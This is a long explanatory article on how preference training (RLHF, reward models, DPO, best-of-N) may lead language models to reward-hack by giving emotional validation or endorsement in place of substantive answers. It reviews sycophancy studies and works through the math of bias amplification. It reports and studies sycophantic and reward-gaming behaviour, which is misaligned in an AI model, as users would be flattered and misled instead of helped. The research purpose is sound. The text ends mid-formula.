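# Reward hacking through emotional validation in preference-trained language models

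## How models are trained on human ratings, and what emotional validation is

Reward hacking through emotional validation is a suspected failure of language models tuned on human ratings. In this kind of tuning, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. Emotional validation means acknowledging a user's feelings or calling them understandable. If raters like validation, a model can earn a high score by offering it without answering the user's question.

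Suppose a user writes that he shouted at a colleague in front of the team because she had missed a deadline. He has felt awful since, and he asks whether he should apologise. One reply is "It's understandable that you feel awful. Yes, apologise, in person and soon, for shouting at her in front of the others. You can bring up the deadline separately." Another is "It's understandable that you feel awful. You've had a lot of pressure on you, and it shows how much you care about the work. Be kind to yourself tonight." A third is "You have nothing to apologise for. She missed the deadline and somebody had to say so."

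These are the validating answer, the validating non-answer and the endorsing reply. The validating answer acknowledges the feeling and also has substance, meaning the part of a reply that answers the question, corrects an error or names a fault. The validating non-answer opens with the same sentence but has no substance. The endorsing reply tells the user that his action was right. This example is cold, but an endorsing reply could just as easily be warm. It answers the question badly, and a critic can point to the sentence that is wrong. The validating non-answer is harder to catch because it has no such sentence. Most research measures endorsement, so most of the available results apply only indirectly to the validating non-answer.

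### The training steps

Before any tuning, a language model just continues text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and facts about the calendar. Developers correct this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies word by word until it reliably answers as an assistant would.

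Imitation teaches the model what a reply looks like, but not which of two fluent replies is better. To teach that, developers collect preference pairs, which are two replies to the same prompt, labeled with the one a rater preferred. Many later projects follow the method that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which they used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine replies to each prompt, and each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They mostly hadn't written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that a contractor may misjudge what the writer wanted. During training, the researchers prioritized helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness, so a rater who reads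 about someone else's bad day at work has to decide whether comfort counts as help.

The next step is to train a reward model on the pairs. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score, and the difference between two replies' scores is used to predict how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. InstructGPT's reward models picked the preferred reply about 72% of the time for raters whose choices were in the training data, and about 70% of the time for other raters. The labels record which reply won but not why. Suppose raters choose the validating answer over a curt refusal to engage because the answer gives advice. The winning reply contains both an acknowledgement and advice, so the reward model may learn to give higher scores for either.

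Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to train the language model, called the policy. The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers subtract a penalty that grows with KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the base policy (the same model before this stage). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on the sort of text it learned from, and a policy that moves far from such text can get high scores that are meaningless. But the penalty probably does little to prevent replies that offer validation instead of an answer. Sympathetic sentences are ordinary text, and if the base policy already writes them, the trained policy can write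 more without moving far from it.

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N, the system generates N replies and returns the one with the highest score, so a larger N gives the reward model more influence over what the user sees. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats both N and the strength of RLHF as settings that control how strongly the system optimises for reward.

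Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the base policy. DPO has the same objective as RLHF under the same assumptions about how raters choose, so the policy still learns the raters' tastes.

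Preference tuning is now one of several training stages. Lambert lists it alongside SFT and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and describes its effect as largely a matter of style and hard-to-quantify preferences. Companies also combine different rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training on a weighted set of signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Depending on the weights, a validating non-answer could lose points for helpfulness but regain them for likeability.

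### What counts as reward hacking

Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", and reward hacking is what happens when the proxy and the real aim come apart. The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on the proxy, and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for what it earns on the true objective. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

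$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then increases the proxy reward but reduces the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, it will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two. If it earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though the reward still leaves out the kitchen. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe as long as what it omits never outweighs what it includes.

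Few proxies pass this test in general. Skalse and colleagues prove that if one considers every possible policy, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases, where one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that this standard is too restrictive and sets a threshold instead. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it then does worse on the true reward than the reference policy did:

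$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

For a chat assistant, the natural reference is the base policy, so the question becomes whether users were better off before the tuning. This is more informative than asking whether some bad pair of policies exists, but it can miss a decline during training. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which proxy and true reward rose together for a while before the true reward collapsed. Partway through such a collapse, a model may still be better than its base policy but worse than it was earlier in training.

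On either definition, a rise in validation is reward hacking only if the replies also serve users worse, for example if fewer of them answer the question or say that shouting was wrong. Suppose a model acknowledges feelings in a fifth of its replies to questions like the one about the colleague before tuning, and in four fifths afterwards. If just as many replies still tell the user to apologise, users are no worse off, and the raters may have taught the model to give more considerate replies.

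The reward itself cannot supply that finding. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for rewards that come from automatic checks. Even a complete training record cannot distinguish a run in which every accepted reply is correct from one in which some are wrong, so someone has to audit replies against a separate standard of correctness. The proof concerns checkers that accept or reject replies. Preference-trained reward models work differently, but the same reasoning applies, because a score fitted to raters' choices cannot show that those choices were poor. Unlike a mathematics problem, the question about the colleague has no answer key. Researchers therefore use stand-ins for the true objective, such as the verdict of an online crowd or the judgement of trained counsellors, and people can reasonably dispute any of them.

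### Sycophancy, and how validation differs from endorsement

Much of the relevant research uses the term sycophancy, which Shapira and colleagues define as the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied stance even when that conflicts with factual accuracy or sound judgement. Researchers have long suspected a link to human ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred, although the same data also rewarded truthfulness. In the simplest cases, the question has a right answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and distinguishes a model that repeats the 5 from one that praises the user excessively. It mentions emotional validation as another form of sycophancy but does not examine it.

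Personal advice rarely has a right answer of that sort. In *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for such cases, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) draw on the sociologist Erving Goffman's notion of face, the self-image that a person wants others to uphold. They call a model socially sycophantic when it protects the user's face to excess. Such a model may validate the user's emotions and perspective, hedge when clear guidance is needed, accept a doubtful premise without comment, or take the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is. One example comes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. A poster wanted payment for looking after a sibling and the house for a week. A human commenter said the poster was at fault. In the quoted passage, GPT-4o said it was understandable to be upset about the lack of compensation and gave no verdict.

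Their category of validation covers both emotions and perspectives, and their sample phrase, "You're right to feel this way", is ambiguous. It can mean that anyone in the user's position would be upset, which is emotional validation, or that the user's grievance is just, which is endorsement. Ordinary readers also fail to separate the two. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire study, found that people who perceive a chatbot as sycophantic also tend to perceive it as empathetic. Endorsement can also be unflattering. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test for companion chatbots, includes a user who says "I'm worthless" and counts a reply as sycophantic if it accepts the self-condemnation. An equally warm reply can acknowledge the feeling and then distinguish one setback from the user's worth as a person.

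There is decent evidence that validation and endorsement vary independently in practice. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice, once with no persona, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies on nine behaviours, which fell statistically into three groups, Soothe (comfort, including emotional validation), Reframe (offering a different reading of events) and Endorse (agreeing with the user about causes and blame). Soothe and Endorse were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Both personas soothed more than the default, the friend by 0.35 standard deviations and the therapist by 0.48, but the friend endorsed more (+0.21) and the therapist slightly less (−0.10). Replies that soothed more also tended to reframe more, which counts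 against the idea that comforting users must mean challenging them less.

None of the nine behaviours concerns whether the reply answered the question, so the study cannot show how common validating non-answers are. Endorsement is also hard to spot. Two clinically trained annotators agreed well on soothing (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on endorsement (0.40). Of 30 instances of endorsement that both annotators identified, a majority vote of lay raters missed 12.

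*FIGS* (2026) separates warmth from endorsement with 50 pairs of replies. The replies in each pair share a warm opening and the same reasoning, but one reaches the conclusion the facts warrant and the other sides with the user regardless. *ELEPHANT*'s automatic scorer for validation flagged nearly all the replies of both kinds. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports the same problem with warm replies that tell a poster he was at fault, and concludes that emotional warmth is "a different construct from endorsement".

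Validation is also often part of a good answer. Lambert illustrates style with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply acknowledges the stress as normal, then suggests one practice run, choosing one or two main points, and rest. The warm reply arguably has more substance. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that moderate validation made an assistant seem warmer, more trustworthy and more competent, while too much risks making it look biased. The study measured people's impressions of replies written for the research, so it doesn't show whether validation helps them. Still, raters who pick the more validating reply are not always making a mistake. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) graded three public collections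 of preference data and found that preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, with the largest margins often appearing where agreement with the user was appropriate.

Even a reply that validates the user's feelings without answering a question is sometimes the right one. Someone who writes only to say that their day went badly has not asked anything and may just want acknowledgement. The same kind of reply fails when the user has asked a question and it does not help them answer it. It would leave the man who shouted at his colleague no closer to deciding whether to apologise.

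## Why human raters favour validating answers

Training can teach a model to validate without answering only if something rewards that behaviour, and the first candidate is the person choosing between two replies. A direct test would show raters a warm reply that skips the question next to a plain reply that answers it, and count how often they pick each. The main studies of raters' choices instead measure whether the winning replies in old preference data are warmer, whether people spot a persuasive falsehood, and how people rate a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel.

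### Warmth in existing preference data

The claim that human ratings encourage sycophancy rests largely on *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In it, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, analysed 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness portion of hh-rlhf, a public dataset of crowd workers' choices. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, empathetic or concise they were. They then estimated how much each feature raised a reply's chance of winning:

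$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if neither does. The weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much raters cared about that feature, and the function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The fitted equation correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from fitting. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, so these features capture most of what a large reward model can predict about the raters.

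With the other features held equal, no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was one of the strongest features, though its exact rank changed with the details of the analysis. The list included empathy but not emotional validation. The paper's chart, which appears to run from the strongest effect to the weakest, puts empathy third, just above relevance to the question and truthfulness. Because the analysis holds the other features equal, this suggests that raters liked empathy for itself, not only because empathetic replies tend to give better advice.

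The same equation gives some reason to doubt that raters would choose a validating non-answer. It adds the effects of each feature, so a warm reply that ignores the question gains for empathy and loses for relevance. If those two weights are as close as they appear in the chart, they roughly cancel, and any loss of useful information would favour the plain answer. This inference is rough because the equation has no term for combinations of features, so it cannot show whether raters forgive irrelevance when a reply is kind.

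For *ELEPHANT*, the benchmark for social sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues analysed preference data closer to personal advice. They used GPT-4o to find personal questions in three preference datasets: 946 in PRISM, 359 in LMSYS and 99 in UltraFeedback. These total 1,404, although the main text of the 2026 version gives 1,445. GPT-4o then marked whether the preferred and the rejected reply to each question contained emotional validation, used indirect language, or accepted the user's framing. The same analysis covered 10,000 pairs from hh-rlhf, half from its helpfulness data and half from its harmlessness data.

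| Share of replies with each trait, preferred vs rejected | Emotional validation | Indirect language | Accepting the framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal questions (PRISM, LMSYS, UltraFeedback) | 38% vs 33% | 58% vs 54% | 18% vs 19% |
| hh-rlhf, harmlessness portion | 6% vs 4% | 49% vs 31% | 31% vs 49% |
| hh-rlhf, helpfulness portion | 4% vs 4% | 45% vs 51% | 79% vs 60% |

On the personal questions, the differences in validation and indirect language were statistically significant, but the difference in framing was not. People supplied the preferences in hh-rlhf and in PRISM, which accounts for about two thirds of the questions. A language model supplied those in UltraFeedback, and Cheng and colleagues do not explain where the LMSYS preferences came from. The first row therefore reflects mostly human preferences, along with some from a language model.

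Preferred replies validate the user slightly more often than rejected ones, by about five in every 100 personal questions. For PRISM and UltraFeedback, the comparison is between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies, which probably makes the gap wider than it would be between two typical replies. *ELEPHANT* reports that language models validate users in 72% of replies to advice questions, compared with 22% for human advisers. Unless training magnifies the five-point gap considerably, something else must also contribute to this 50-point difference.

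The hh-rlhf results are weaker still. In the helpfulness portion, the one Sharma and colleagues studied, preferred replies were no more validating than rejected ones. This does not necessarily contradict the finding on empathy, because validation was rare in both groups and *ELEPHANT* compares raw rates without holding other features equal. The harmlessness portion does show a difference, but many of its preferred replies are refusals. GPT-4o was instructed to count phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear this" as validation, so some of the difference may just reflect polite refusals.

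GPT-4o also had no instruction to check whether a reply answered the question, so it counted a reply as validating whether it acknowledged the feeling and then gave good advice or stopped after the acknowledgement. Similarly, the measure of indirect language counts "Here are some steps you can consider" as indirect even when the steps are useful. These datasets therefore show that raters lean slightly towards gentler wording on personal questions, but not whether they would choose a gentler reply that doesn't answer the question over a blunter one that does.

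### Whether raters notice a wrong answer

Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when the agreeable reply is false. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from a set of trick questions and a podcast on health myths, and the rest from GPT-4. In each prompt, the user states a misconception, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and asks for a comment.

The experiment used a bare correction ("Actually, that doesn't seem right to me"), a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that argued for the falsehood. In the example about the sun, the sycophantic reply claimed that filters on NASA's cameras make it look white. To make these replies as persuasive as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one a preference model scored highest.

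The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually preferred a correction that included an explanation to the sycophantic reply. But on the hardest misconceptions, which Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true, the preference model still preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time.

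In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, five crowd workers compared each explained correction with a sycophantic reply. They tended to pick the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The paper shows the human rates only on a chart, and its exact figures of 95% and 45% are for the preference model.

The 95% figure comes from comparing a detailed argument with one dismissive sentence, so it may reflect a preference for explanation more than a preference for agreement. If so, there is slightly less reason to worry about validating non-answers, since they don't explain anything either.

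The crowd workers who chose false, sycophantic replies were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the replies were not flattering them. They also had no internet access. Most likely, they chose these replies because they couldn't tell they were false.

### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

A rater who has something at stake may behave differently. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) studies people who were imagining or describing their own conflicts, and it measures endorsement.

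The paper begins by comparing 11 language models with human advisers. According to the abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Press accounts differ on whether this means percent or percentage points, but the paper's chart shows that it means percentage points. On 3,027 general advice questions, humans endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rates were on average 48 points higher, at about 87%. The models therefore endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as humans did.

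Cheng and colleagues selected 2,000 r/AmITheAsshole posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human baseline for endorsement is zero. The models endorsed the poster in 51% of these cases.

These rates count only replies that explicitly affirmed or rejected the user's action. For the general advice questions, the median model had 885 such replies out of 3,027, so the rates leave out most replies. Some of the omitted replies may validate the user without answering the question, and others may be good answers to questions that didn't call for a verdict.

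Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how people react to endorsement. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit conflicts. They then read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the community's judgement, which they had not seen. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour.

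In all three experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies 0.46 to 0.90 points higher in quality on a seven-point scale, an increase of roughly 9% to 15%. In the first experiment and the live chat, they reported 6% to 9% more trust in the system and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

Endorsement also made participants feel more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the real ones. It reduced their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

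The first experiment also varied tone, which is the part most relevant to emotional validation. Half of the participants read a warm, human-like reply, and the other half read a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to repair the relationship, or how they rated the reply's quality. Its only significant effect was on moral trust, meaning belief in the system's integrity. Endorsement increased this trust less when the reply was warm.

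In this experiment, people gave higher ratings to replies that told them they were right, and a friendlier manner did not measurably raise the quality rating. This is some evidence that warmth alone does not earn high scores. But the warm style involved emotion, informality and a sense of personal connection, which is not the same as acknowledging a particular feeling. Every reply also took a position on the conflict, so participants never rated a warm reply that said nothing about who was at fault.

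The researchers decided against including a neutral reply because they found that people often read neutral replies as implicit approval. A validating non-answer may have the same effect. For example, a user who asks whether he was wrong to shout, and gets only sympathy, may conclude that he was not wrong. The reply could then earn some of the extra rating that people give to endorsement, even though it contains no verdict.

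The experiments also differ from ordinary preference labeling in that each participant saw and rated only one kind of reply, while preference labelers see two replies to the same prompt. Seeing a blunt reply beside a flattering one might make the flattery more obvious or make the blunt reply look unkind.

### Possible reasons for the preference

The simplest explanation is that validation comforts people immediately, and raters judge a reply within moments of reading it, before anyone has tried its advice. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Social Sycophancy*, an earlier version of the *ELEPHANT* paper, that emotional validation without critique can bring short-term comfort while encouraging emotional dependence. In their example, a user asks how to stop overthinking when people don't text back. A human adviser suggested remembering all the times the user had been unable to reply, while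 GPT-4o called the anxiety "completely understandable" and told the user they were not alone.

People also value seeing themselves as decent and honourable, and Cheng and colleagues argue in their *Science* study that an affirming reply supports this view without requiring any change in behaviour. This would apply most to people rating replies about their own lives. A contractor rating a reply to a stranger gets little comfort from it, though he may imagine how the stranger would feel.

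Raters may also favour validating answers because they share the user's belief. Someone who thinks the sun looks yellow from space will mark the sycophantic reply as correct in good faith. The same could happen with a quarrel, if the rater also thinks that a missed deadline justifies shouting. Shared belief and a taste for flattery give a reward model the same training signal, because the agreeing reply wins either way. But if shared belief is responsible, rather than a taste for flattery, the preference should disappear among raters who disagree with the user. Nobody has reported splitting the hh-rlhf choices by what each rater believed, and there is no obvious way to do so with the dataset.

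Raters may also favour validation more when they wrote the prompt themselves. This author-coupling conjecture was untested when first stated. The hh-rlhf crowd workers and PRISM participants rated replies to their own messages, while most of the contractors who rated replies for InstructGPT were reading other people's prompts. If the conjecture is right, datasets whose raters wrote the prompts should show a stronger preference for validation, as should thumbs-up ratings from chat users.

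The existing evidence is only loosely relevant to author coupling, which might lead us to expect endorsement to raise ratings more when people judge replies about their own conflicts. In the *Science* study, endorsement raised quality ratings by 0.64 and 0.90 points when people imagined the conflict, but by only 0.46 when the conflict was their own. However, the imagined conflicts involved one written reply, while the real ones involved a live chat. Participants who imagine themselves in a conflict may also already feel some of its author's need for approval.

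Reddit comments, however, suggest that strangers don't always reward validation. *ELEPHANT* compares models with top-voted human comments, and only 7% of those comments validated the poster when the poster was at fault. But these strangers had come to a forum whose purpose is to deliver verdicts. A proper test would have both the prompt's author and a stranger choose between the same pairs of replies.

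Finally, substance is hard to judge. A rater can recognise sympathy from the first sentence, but to assess advice about a colleague he needs to know the colleague, or at least think through what would happen if the user followed it. The misconception experiment supports this explanation best, because workers made worse choices as the facts got harder to check. Raters also favour length and technical language, perhaps for similar reasons.

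In the *Science* study, participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it only repeated their own view. In the second experiment, which presented replies as coming from either a person or an AI, endorsement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. These people did not seem to know that they were choosing comforting answers over impartial ones.

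Several of these explanations could apply to the same choice, but they suggest different remedies. Using more careful raters and giving them more time would help if raters have trouble judging substance, but it would do little if they can already see that a reply skips the question and like it anyway.

### Whether preferring validation is a mistake

Some users want only comfort, so raters who reward it may be judging correctly. Cheng and colleagues accept much of this in *ELEPHANT*. They call the right amount of validation highly dependent on context, and think it helps, for example, when a new mother asks how to be more confident when making friends. Human advisers also behave as though validation is sometimes appropriate. On r/AmITheAsshole, 25% of top comments to posters the community considered blameless were validating, compared with 7% of those to posters it considered at fault. If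 raters make the same distinction, it is useful for a model to learn it from them.

The *Science* study is the main evidence against this defence, because people gave higher ratings to replies that left them less willing to make amends. But in the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault. The disapproving chatbot criticised people either way, so participants who had behaved well would have been right to give it a lower rating.

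The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because the Reddit community had already judged the person to be in the wrong. A critic could still reject that community's standards, or deny that the person at fault should always apologise. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's judgements reflect a particular population, but report that their comparison of models with humans gives similar results when online crowd workers provide the baseline instead.

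People who want comfort may knowingly prefer support to advice, but this defence is weaker for endorsement than for emotional validation. Participants who called the endorsing chatbot objective believed they had received a fair judgement, so it's hard to argue that they knowingly made that choice. Emotional validation causes less of this confusion because it doesn't involve judging who was right. The confusion returns when users ask for a verdict and take sympathy as a favourable one.

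Whether a rater has made a mistake therefore depends on what the user wanted and what the other reply offered. If both replies answer the question, preferring the warmer one is not a mistake. Even choosing sympathy over an answer could be defensible if the man who shouted at his colleague asked about apologising but mostly wanted to hear that he wasn't a bad person. A contractor reading his message has to guess what he wanted. The man could say, but he might rate the replies differently a week later, after facing his colleague, than he would have on the night.

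## How the reward model learns this preference and training amplifies it

Raters in existing preference data favour validation only slightly, yet trained models validate users far more often than human advisers do. Part of this difference may arise after raters make their choices. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira and colleagues trace a preference from raters to the reward model and then to the policy, and work out when training strengthens it.

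Their theory concerns endorsement. It compares replies that agree with a user's stated or implied false claim with replies that correct it. A footnote lists emotional validation among the broader meanings of sycophancy, but the paper does not analyse it. Applying the theory to replies that validate the user without answering the question is therefore an extension. This extension is possible because the theorems about optimisation hold for any measurable trait of a reply, but the paper's experiments do not directly support it because they all measure agreement.

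### From raters' choices to scores

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model to turn the difference between two replies' scores into a predicted choice. For a prompt $x$ and two replies $y$ and $y'$, the probability that a rater prefers $y$ is

$$P_x(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If the two scores are equal, raters split evenly. A lead of one unit gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two units gives 88%. Conversely, a win rate of $p$ implies a lead of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds, so a 60% win rate implies a lead of 0.41 and a 99% win rate implies 4.60.

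In one of the prompts that Shapira and colleagues use, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that he thinks the answer is yes. Some replies will agree with him and others will correct him. A comparison between two agreeing replies can't teach the reward model whether to favour agreement. Only a mixed pair, with one reply of each kind, can do that. The paper therefore summarises the raters' leaning with the mixed-pair bias statistic, which is the average log-odds over all mixed pairs:

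$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P_x(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing reply and $y_0$ a correcting one, both drawn from the base policy. The corresponding quantity for the reward model is the mean reward gap, the average score of agreeing replies minus the average score of correcting replies:

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}[r(x,y_1)] - \mathbb{E}_{y_0}[r(x,y_0)]$$

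If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and the reward model has unlimited data, the reward model predicts every win rate exactly. The score difference in each pair then equals that pair's log-odds, so the average score difference equals the average log-odds. Under these conditions, a reward model that favours agreement accurately reproduces the raters' preference for it, which is why Shapira and colleagues call sycophancy a feature of the preference distribution and not a failure of reward modelling.

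Trained reward models show some evidence of this. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four of them with human raters and found that they favoured agreeable replies about as strongly as people did, although they diverged from people much more on jargon and vagueness. Checking agreement between raters would not reveal such a bias if they all share it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this point about biases from raters' shared working conditions, and the same reasoning applies to a shared taste for comfort.

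### Why a majority preference is not enough

It seems obvious that if raters usually prefer agreement, the reward model will score agreement higher on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this doesn't follow. Suppose agreeing replies win with probability 0.6 on 90% of mixed pairs, and with probability 0.01 on the remaining 10%. This could happen if nine in ten agreeing replies are plausible and the tenth is so bad that almost nobody picks it. Agreeing replies then win

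$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.54$$

of all comparisons. The average log-odds, however, is

$$0.9 \times 0.405 + 0.1 \times (-4.595) \approx -0.09.$$

Raters choose agreeing replies 54% of the time, but the reward model gives those replies a lower average score. A near-certain loss implies a score difference about eleven times as large as a mild win does, so a few terrible agreeing replies can outweigh many slightly preferred ones. Studies of preference data usually count wins and losses, which accurately describes raters' choices but doesn't show whether the reward model scores agreeing replies higher or lower on average.

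Real choices also may not fit any set of scores. If raters prefer reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, no scores can reproduce all three preferences. For such cases, Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result:

$$\Delta(x) \geq B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

The term $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities must lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If they lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the correction is about 0.22. The theorem then guarantees a positive gap only if the raters' bias is larger than 0.22, which corresponds to choosing agreement in about 55.5% of comparisons for every mixed pair. Many of the leanings measured in preference data are about this small. In a four-reply example constructed in the paper, the bias statistic is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of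 −0.07, so the two can have opposite signs, though perhaps uncommonly.

### How training shifts the replies

If the optimisation in RLHF is perfect, the resulting policy has a simple form:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Each reply's probability under the base policy is multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, and $Z$ rescales the results to sum to one. $\beta$ sets the strength of optimisation, and a higher value means a weaker KL penalty.

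Now let $g$ be 1 if a reply has some trait and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues show that training changes the share of replies with the trait by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}.$$

The covariance is positive if, among the base policy's own replies, those with the trait have larger weights $e^{\beta r}$ on average. When optimisation is weak, the change in the trait's frequency is approximately $\beta$ times the covariance between the trait and the reward, and it has the same sign as the mean reward gap. A positive rater bias in the mixed pairs produces a positive gap in the reward model, which makes the trait more common after light training.

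Suppose 30% of the base policy's replies to the question about shouting at a colleague validate the user without answering, and each of these scores one unit above all the others. Their odds are 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. At $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds by $e \approx 2.72$, which gives 1.16, or a share of 54%. Stronger optimisation at $\beta = 2$, with the raters' preferences unchanged, multiplies the original odds by $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and raises the share to 76%.

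A lead of one unit is a strong preference, with raters choosing the validating non-answer 73% of the time. The measured preferences for agreement are smaller. *From Preference Data to Personalization* graded about 18,000 comparisons in hh-rlhf. The preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of them and less agreeable in 24.9%. Excluding ties, the log-odds that the more agreeable reply was preferred is about 0.35. If the reward gap for validating non-answers were this size, the share in the example would rise from 30% to 38% at $\beta = 1$, and it would take $\beta = 5$ to reach 72%. The conversion is rough, because it relies on counted wins and the replies also differed in other ways. It suggests that a preference of the size found in the data can change behaviour substantially, but only under fairly strong optimisation.

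The effect also depends on how often the base policy already shows the trait. For a trait that a reply either has or lacks, the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trait's share of base replies. If the base policy never writes validating non-answers, multiplying their probability by any number still gives zero. If it writes one in a thousand, then in the same example $\beta = 2$ raises the share only to about 0.7%. A policy that almost always writes them also changes little, because the share has little room to grow. In the factual case, Shapira and colleagues see this as good news for models that are confident in their own knowledge whatever the user believes. For validation, it means the example replies used in supervised fine-tuning matter, because they help determine how often the base policy validates without answering.

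Rare replies can become common if their reward is high enough. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example with three possible replies, two with probability 49% each and one with 2%. The rare reply is the least acceptable, but a flaw in the reward gives it the highest score. The better of the two common replies also scores higher than the other, so the reward looks sensible until strong optimisation shifts probability to the rare reply. By the formula above, a reply that starts at 2% reaches half of all output once $\beta$ times its reward advantage over the others is about 3.9.

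### Best-of-N and strong optimisation

Best-of-N has a similar formula, which is exact for the sampling procedure and not only for an ideal version of training:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = N\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\; U^{N-1}\big)$$

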